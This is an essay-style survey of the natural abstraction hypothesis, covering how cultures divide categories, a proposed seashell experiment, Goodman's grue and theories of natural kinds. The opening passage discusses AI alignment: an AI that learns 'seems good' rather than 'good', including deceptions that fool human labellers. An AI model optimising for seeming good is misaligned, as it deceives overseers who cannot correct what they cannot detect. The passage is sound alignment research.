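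Now suppose that investigators discover the truth about the 20 outcomes and correct the labels. "Good" then predicts all 1,000, "seems good" gets 20 wrong, and the 141-bit advantage shifts to "good". The data must include cases in which the two concepts differ and somebody knows the right answer. Such cases are easy to find for some concepts, since a jeweller, for example, can test whether a stone that looks like a diamond is one. For human values, people would first have to agree on what counts as having been fooled.

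Researchers on both sides think that identifying a concept is a separate problem from learning it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update argued that giving an AI a mind more like ours would make it more likely to contain our value concepts, but wouldn't make those concepts easier to point at. Yudkowsky also doubted that present methods could reliably direct an AI at a chosen goal, even if the AI's concepts included a good match for it, and guessed that this was where he and Wentworth disagreed most. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to do it either. He hopes researchers will learn to read a network's concepts well enough to connect its planning directly to the right one. To do that, they would have to tell "good" from "seems good" inside the network, even when the network can detect a deception that has fooled them.

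## When cultures divide the world differently

People with the same kind of brain, living under the same physics, often have different categories for containers, colours, kin and fairness, which is a difficulty for the hypothesis. An early commenter thought this made its strong form false, and added that even researchers within one academic field come up with different abstractions. The commenter suggested separating the claim that there is a limited number of useful abstractions from the much stronger claim that each phenomenon has a single natural abstraction that every good learner will find.

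Wentworth and others have explained cultural variation in five ways. Only some of these explanations are consistent with two communities still making the same predictions, which the translation theorem requires.

### Five explanations of a disagreement

Two communities sometimes label the same concept differently. Different peoples have measured length in cubits, stadia, yards and metres. None of these units is natural, and with a different history people would probably have chosen others. But anyone who knows a length in one unit can convert it to another, so the units carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell count latents that determine each other as one latent, so on their view length is the natural category and the unit is only a label. The theorem applies directly, because people who use cubits make the same predictions as people who use metres about whether a beam will fit through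 a doorway.

Two descriptions can contain the same information and still be hard to translate into each other. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island, off to one side of the route, that moves beneath the stars while the canoe stays still. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, but navigators sometimes use an island that doesn't exist. The navigators in turn had great trouble with maps drawn from above. In principle one can convert either picture into the other, because both describe where the canoe is relative to the islands. In his 2025 update, John Wentworth acknowledges that natural latents specify what information has to pass from place to place, but reveal much less about how a mind should represent it. Two people can therefore have equivalent latents and still find each other very hard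 to understand.

Communities may also have encountered different things, as when people who know only firs fail to recognise an acacia as a tree. Alfred Harwood, who argues against the hypothesis in *Abstractions are not Natural*, accepts this explanation for why a man on North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid outsiders, might have no concept of a laptop. The theorem doesn't apply to such communities at first, because they expect different things.

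Shared experience can bring people's expectations closer together. Suppose one village has seen 20 swans, all white, and another has seen 10 white and 10 black. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next swan is white is to add one imaginary swan of each colour to the count and take the fraction that are white. This gives 21/22, or 95%, in the first village and 50% in the second. If both villages then watch the same 200 swans, half of them white, their estimates become 55% and 50%. Wentworth expects that enough data will overwhelm nearly any difference in starting assumptions. That is reasonable for swans, which people can count, but less so for questions that experience rarely answers clearly.

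One community can draw finer distinctions than another. In 1911 the anthropologist Franz Boas listed four Inuit words, for snow on the ground, falling snow, drifting snow and a snowdrift. Later writers inflated the number to dozens or hundreds. Wentworth mentions 17 to illustrate his point that each finer concept is as definite as the broad one.

Suppose skiers distinguish powder, crust and slush, and their neighbours call all three "snow". Take two patches of one field as the parts. If either patch alone is enough to show that the field is covered in snow, and the skiers' category accounts for everything the patches have in common, then the theorem proved earlier implies that "snow" is a function of the skiers' category, so each of the skiers' words falls wholly inside or wholly outside "snow". The two groups share predictions if the neighbours can see the differences and merely lack words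 for them, but not if the neighbours can't tell which kind of snow will bear a person's weight.

In other cases the world supports several good groupings, and each community uses some of them. Calendars are an example. Grouping days by season helps to predict temperatures and harvests, while grouping them by the phase of the moon helps to predict tides and how dark the night will be. The Islamic calendar follows the moon and has a year of about 354 days, while the Gregorian calendar follows the sun and has 365. People who use different calendars can still agree completely about tides and harvests, so this explanation keeps the assumption that different communities make the same predictions.

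However, this explanation gives up another assumption, that the two cultures' categories are natural over the same parts. By the theorem, if people make the same predictions, any two latents that are natural over the same parts must determine each other. The phase of the moon doesn't determine the season, so both can be natural only over different parts, such as tides and moonlight for the phase, and temperature and day length for the season. Anyone who says that two cultures have chosen different natural categories has to specify the parts that go with each, or the explanation conflicts with the theorem.

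Finally, people may have changed the world so that the clusters differ between societies, as they would if carmakers in one country filled the gap between minivans and pickup trucks. Weeks, for example, have varied in length. The Romans held markets every eight days, the Igbo of Nigeria every four and the Javanese every five. Once offices and schools follow a seven-day week, it affects traffic and the demand for electricity, and a visitor without a calendar could discover it from the records of any large town. A commenter suggested to Wentworth that even an unnatural category can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, and he agreed. People who know only their own society will then make different predictions, but two observers who both study Paris can still agree that traffic will be lighter there on Sunday.

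### Could any disagreement count against the hypothesis?

With five explanations, a defender can account for almost any difference after seeing it. If each explanation independently covered half of all conceivable differences, only one in 32 would count against the hypothesis.

American law traditionally gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height, until aeroplanes made this impractical and the law changed. One commenter took this to show that concepts depend on people's purposes and tools. Wentworth answered that legal definitions are only proxies for natural concepts, and that people are bad at writing them. He may be right about landownership, but the same answer would explain away any change in a definition.

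The objection is fair as long as defenders choose an explanation afterwards. But each explanation has consequences of its own, which could turn out to be false:

| Explanation | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Different labels | Knowing how one community classifies an object leaves real doubt about how the other does, as with English "jar" and Chinese *ping* |
| Different samples | People with long experience of the same things still don't form the concept |
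| Finer distinctions | The categories cross, so that a narrow one lies partly inside a broad one and partly outside it |
| Several stable groupings | A standard procedure that sorts the same objects from many starting points never produces one community's grouping |
| A changed world | The communities disagree just as much about things that nobody has altered, or measurements of the altered things show no difference |

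Harwood describes an observation that could test the different-samples explanation. If the islander moved to a city, worked as a programmer and used a laptop for ten hours a day, but still had no concept of a laptop, "laptop" would not be a natural abstraction. Soviet calendar changes may provide a test of the last explanation. In 1929 the Soviet Union began replacing the seven-day week with a five-day one, and later a six-day one, before restoring the seven-day week in 1940. Factory records from those years could show whether the pattern of work changed along with the official week.

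Wentworth has also said that finding a continuous range of natural abstractions would count against the hypothesis as a whole. He expects the natural abstractions in any environment to form a discrete set. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but different minds shouldn't have a continuous range of slightly different tree concepts. A commenter doubted that the set would be discrete, because the best way to compress a picture changes gradually as the requirements change, and concepts might do the same. Wentworth replied with a diagram of six clumps of points. He argued that different procedures may put the centres of the clumps in slightly different places, but they will still group the points into six clumps, two rows, three columns or one big group, and not into anything in between.

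That works when things fall into separate clumps. Colour words, however, seem to divide a continuous range, so a defender of the hypothesis must either accept them as counterexamples or deny that they name natural abstractions. I think the second response is right for colours. But a defender who gives it for every domain without gaps limits the hypothesis to domains where cultures were likely to agree anyway.

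### A test with two communities

The five explanations are easiest to tell apart with objects that neither community has made or met before. Suppose researchers find two inland communities that speak unrelated languages, and bring both the same 120 seashells from a distant coast. Sixty of the shells belong to a few species with clear gaps between them. The researchers pick the other 60 to fill a continuous range of shapes and sizes. The test then has four steps:

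1. Before anyone sees the shells, the researchers measure properties such as weight, thickness, colour and the sound a shell makes when tapped. A computer sorts each set of 60 from many starting points, using several choices of properties, and the researchers publish every grouping that proves stable.
2. People in both communities handle the shells, then guess facts that the researchers have hidden, such as the weight of a shell they can only see. This continues until the two communities' guesses agree, which is the assumption the theorem needs.
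3. Each person sorts the shells without naming them. Other people learn a made-up word from three examples and pick out the remaining shells it applies to.
4. The researchers compare the two communities' groupings with each other and with the published list.

If the groupings match but the names differ, the communities differ only in their labels. If one community's groups fit inside the other's, it draws finer distinctions. If the groups partly overlap but are all on the list of stable groupings, the communities have chosen different stable groupings. Different samples or a changed world can't explain the disagreement, because everyone has handled the same shells and nobody made them. Partly overlapping groups that aren't on the list would therefore count against the hypothesis, at least for seashells.

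A match means little unless the list is short. Suppose 60 shells are measured on ten properties, and someone divides them into two groups by choosing one property and a cutoff. Each property allows up to 59 different divisions, so there are up to 590 in total. If four of the 590 are on the list, someone choosing at random would pick a listed one less than 1% of the time. If 200 are on the list, the chance is about a third.

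The shells without gaps are the control. If the categories come from the world, people should agree much less about these shells than about the others. Equal agreement on both sets would suggest that the agreement comes from human vision and habits.

### What depends on the observer

Even if every human community passed such a test, the categories might be natural only for creatures with our senses and goals. Another researcher raised this with Wentworth in a published conversation about gases. Pressure seems useful because we care about large-scale behaviour, but it would be useless to someone who cared only about where one molecule was.

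Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary even for an observer who cared about the molecule's position, because after many collisions no realistic measurement would predict that position any better. The other researcher answered that the summary then depends on which facts an observer's senses can detect, so an observer with different senses might need a different one, and Wentworth agreed.

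Harwood goes further in *Abstractions are not Natural*. He describes a game played on a six-by-six grid of black or white pixels. One version rewards a player for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another rewards a white outer rim and a black square of 16 pixels in the middle. Players with too little memory to store a rule for every pixel would presumably learn "top half" and "bottom half" in the first version, and "rim" and "middle" in the second. These two sets of categories are unrelated. In each half, 10 of the 18 pixels belong to the rim, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help a player guess whether it is on the rim.

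A commenter pointed out that the pixels start out random, so both pairs of categories come from the players' goals rather than the environment. If the players shared one board, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. This is a good reply, similar to the argument that aliens would need to know our laws, but it also confirms Harwood's point that goals can determine which categories a mind needs. He concludes that if two minds must have similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals before they converge, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

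Of these requirements, Wentworth accepted only the need for similar surroundings. Minds with different senses can still converge if they are capable enough. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but have learned to use both. He added that if minds with different goals and limits failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, provided that those goals and limits reward general-purpose abilities and the minds have them. In the conversation about gases, he illustrated the role of such abilities with a board game whose players learn how to win only near the end. Until then they have to gather resources and information that would help with almost any goal, so they need many of the same concepts.

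This is plausible, but "capable enough" needs an independent measure. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any mind that fails to converge as too weak to count. Harwood also objects that learning a concept on purpose is different from arriving at it naturally. Biologists studied for years to understand the dance honeybees use to tell one another where food is, and most people have no use for the bees' categories. Comparing human cultures is a fairer test of the hypothesis than comparing humans with bees, because people from any community can learn another's concepts, which avoids the problem of capability.

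Goals matter more when the full summary is too large for a mind to hold. One commenter compared this to file compression, where the best method depends on what the user wants only when some information must be discarded. For example, a shepherd and a customs officer could both rely on the general properties of dogs, while the shepherd also remembers how dogs herd and the officer remembers how well they smell drugs.

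Wentworth replied that, as with dogs, people can refer to a summary without working it out. People kept calling the same things trees after they learned from microscopes that wood is made of cells. Even so, two communities that refer to the same latent may know very different parts of it.

### Grue and the choice of properties

The shell test also depends on somebody's list of properties. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 how much can depend on such a choice. Under his definition, which Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, quote, an object is "grue" if people examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. (Linguists' "grue" words are a different matter.)

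Suppose the date in the definition of "grue" is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we generalise from "green", we expect emeralds first examined next year to be green, and if we generalise from "grue", we expect them to be blue. Needing a date in its definition doesn't rule out "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a date to define "green".

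The redundancy condition does favour "green" in one respect. Consider a simpler version of "grue" that means green before the date and blue after it. Suppose an object is equally likely to be green or blue, and we have lost track of time, so the date is equally likely to have passed or not. A glimpse of the object shows whether it is green but leaves the chance that it is grue at 50%. Checking a calendar without seeing the object also leaves that chance at 50%, so we need both pieces of information. Separate glimpses of the object therefore each reveal whether it is green, but none of them reveals whether it is grue. This depends on our being able to see colours without knowing the date, whereas an eye that detected "grue" directly would also have to keep track of the date.

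But the theorem doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because its two conditions start from the probabilities an observer assigns to future observations, and Goodman asked which probabilities we should assign. People who expect emeralds to stay green and people who expect them to be blue next year don't share predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If they did, it would apply, and "grue until New Year and bleen afterwards" would just be a longer way of saying "green".

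The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical solution, in which concepts are regions in a space built from people's judgements of similarity. A natural concept's region must be convex, meaning that everything between any two members is also a member. On a chart of colour against time, green is an unbroken band, while grue jumps from green to blue on the chosen date. But on a chart with grue and bleen on one axis, green is the one that jumps.

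Gärdenfors defends the human axes because concepts built on them helped our ancestors survive. Scholz and Vosgerau object that poor reasoning can also help a creature survive, and that our colour concepts differ greatly from the physical spectrum of light. Comparing cultures can't settle this dispute because, although no known community expects emeralds to turn blue, all of them share the evolutionary history that Gärdenfors appeals to.

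### Categories that serve many agents

In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall sets grue aside by assuming that we already know which features of things are genuine. She then asks what makes a group of things with those features a natural kind. She answers that the category has to serve both actual inquirers and "neighbouring agents", whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. It has to work well for most of them, but it needn't be the best category for all of them. Usefulness to us isn't enough, because if people cared only about picking out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium, those four objects still wouldn't be a natural kind.

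She gives two reasons to expect such categories. First, features cluster, so inquirers who care about different features will often end up with the same group. Second, some things play a part in many different systems. Neurons, for example, help to explain the behaviour of both snails and seals, so biologists with different questions would need the category. But someone who cared only about tooth wear, for example, might group an animal with other species from the same place, because tooth wear depends partly on diet. Species still count as natural kinds, because most neighbouring inquirers would have wider interests.

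On this view, a culture's not using a category isn't in itself evidence against the category. It matters more whether the category would serve people in that culture well if they used it. Researchers could test this by teaching each community the other's categories and measuring whether people's predictions about new objects improved.

Cultures can also agree on a category that isn't natural. Franklin-Hall argues that constellations aren't natural kinds, because people could have divided the sky in other ways that were just as good for navigation. Yet in 2022 Charles Kemp and colleagues compared constellations from 27 cultures and found that many cultures had grouped the same stars, largely because people tend to connect bright stars that look close together. Orion's main stars are at very different distances from Earth, so someone in another part of the galaxy wouldn't see the same figure.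 All human cultures look at the sky from the same place, which makes them a narrow sample of possible observers.

Franklin-Hall differs from Wentworth mainly in the role she gives to agreement. He treats agreement between minds as a consequence of the world's structure, so energy would summarise a gas even if nobody existed to measure it. She thinks a kind is natural because it serves many agents, and she accepts that people decide how similar to us an agent must be to count as a neighbour. Her account is easier to defend for categories that have no formal argument behind them, but it has no result comparable to the translation theorem.

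### Orcs and hysteria

Scholz and Vosgerau object that Gärdenfors's theory of natural categories can't distinguish real categories like dogs from fictional ones like orcs. The concept of an orc is tidy and easy to learn, so it probably meets his requirements as well as the concept of a dog does. They conclude that he has described which concepts are economical for a mind, and that he is wrong to call these concepts "natural". In their view, natural concepts are the ones people discover by interacting with the real world.

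They aimed this criticism at Gärdenfors, and it applies less directly to natural latents, whose parts are pieces of the world. No one can collect 1,000 orcs, but two large random batches of fantasy novels would give much the same impression of what orcs are like. The features of orcs are therefore a reasonable candidate for a latent over stories, though not over animals. Anyone who claims that a category is natural has to specify whether they mean a latent over things in the world or over texts about them, especially if the evidence comes from a language model trained mainly on text.

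The same problem affects comparisons between cultures, because the translation theorem requires two groups to make the same predictions but doesn't require those predictions to be true. Doctors once believed that childlessness gave women a distinctive set of symptoms, including delusions, insomnia and shortness of breath. Franklin-Hall explains that this belief led some people to conclude that "hysteria" was a real kind of disease, although no such set of symptoms existed. Two doctors who shared the belief could have translated the concept perfectly between their languages. They would have had to compare the health of women with and without children to find the mistake.

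### One definition for chairs, dogs and laws

Wentworth and Lorell apply one definition to the position of a chair, the general properties of dogs and a country's laws. A commenter on John Wentworth's 2025 update objected that this lumps together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular solid object and a kind like "tree". The commenter recommended studying individual words in detail first, and compared the approach to a mistake Francis Bacon attributed to Aristotle's followers, that of going straight from a few examples to a general theory. Another reader could see that heat spreads according to universal physical laws, but couldn't see what that has in common with a made-up category like "cakes".

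This criticism isn't decisive, because the definition's two conditions concern only the shared information, whatever produced it. Two regions of a gas share information because molecules collide, and two cakes share it because cooks follow similar recipes. Similarly, we calculate an average the same way for heights and rents, although different things determine them.

The complaint is much stronger as a criticism of the evidence. A successful calculation for a gas doesn't make it more likely that a law satisfies the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell describe natural latents as a foundation, and hope to build richer structures from them that are closer to everyday concepts. Until they do, we have to judge the evidence for objects, kinds and institutions separately.

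The evidence two communities need to share depends on the categories they are comparing. Their members can point to the pieces of the same chair, so they can easily agree on its parts. They can compare their concepts of dogs only if they have met similar dogs, and their concepts of theft only if they study the same society.
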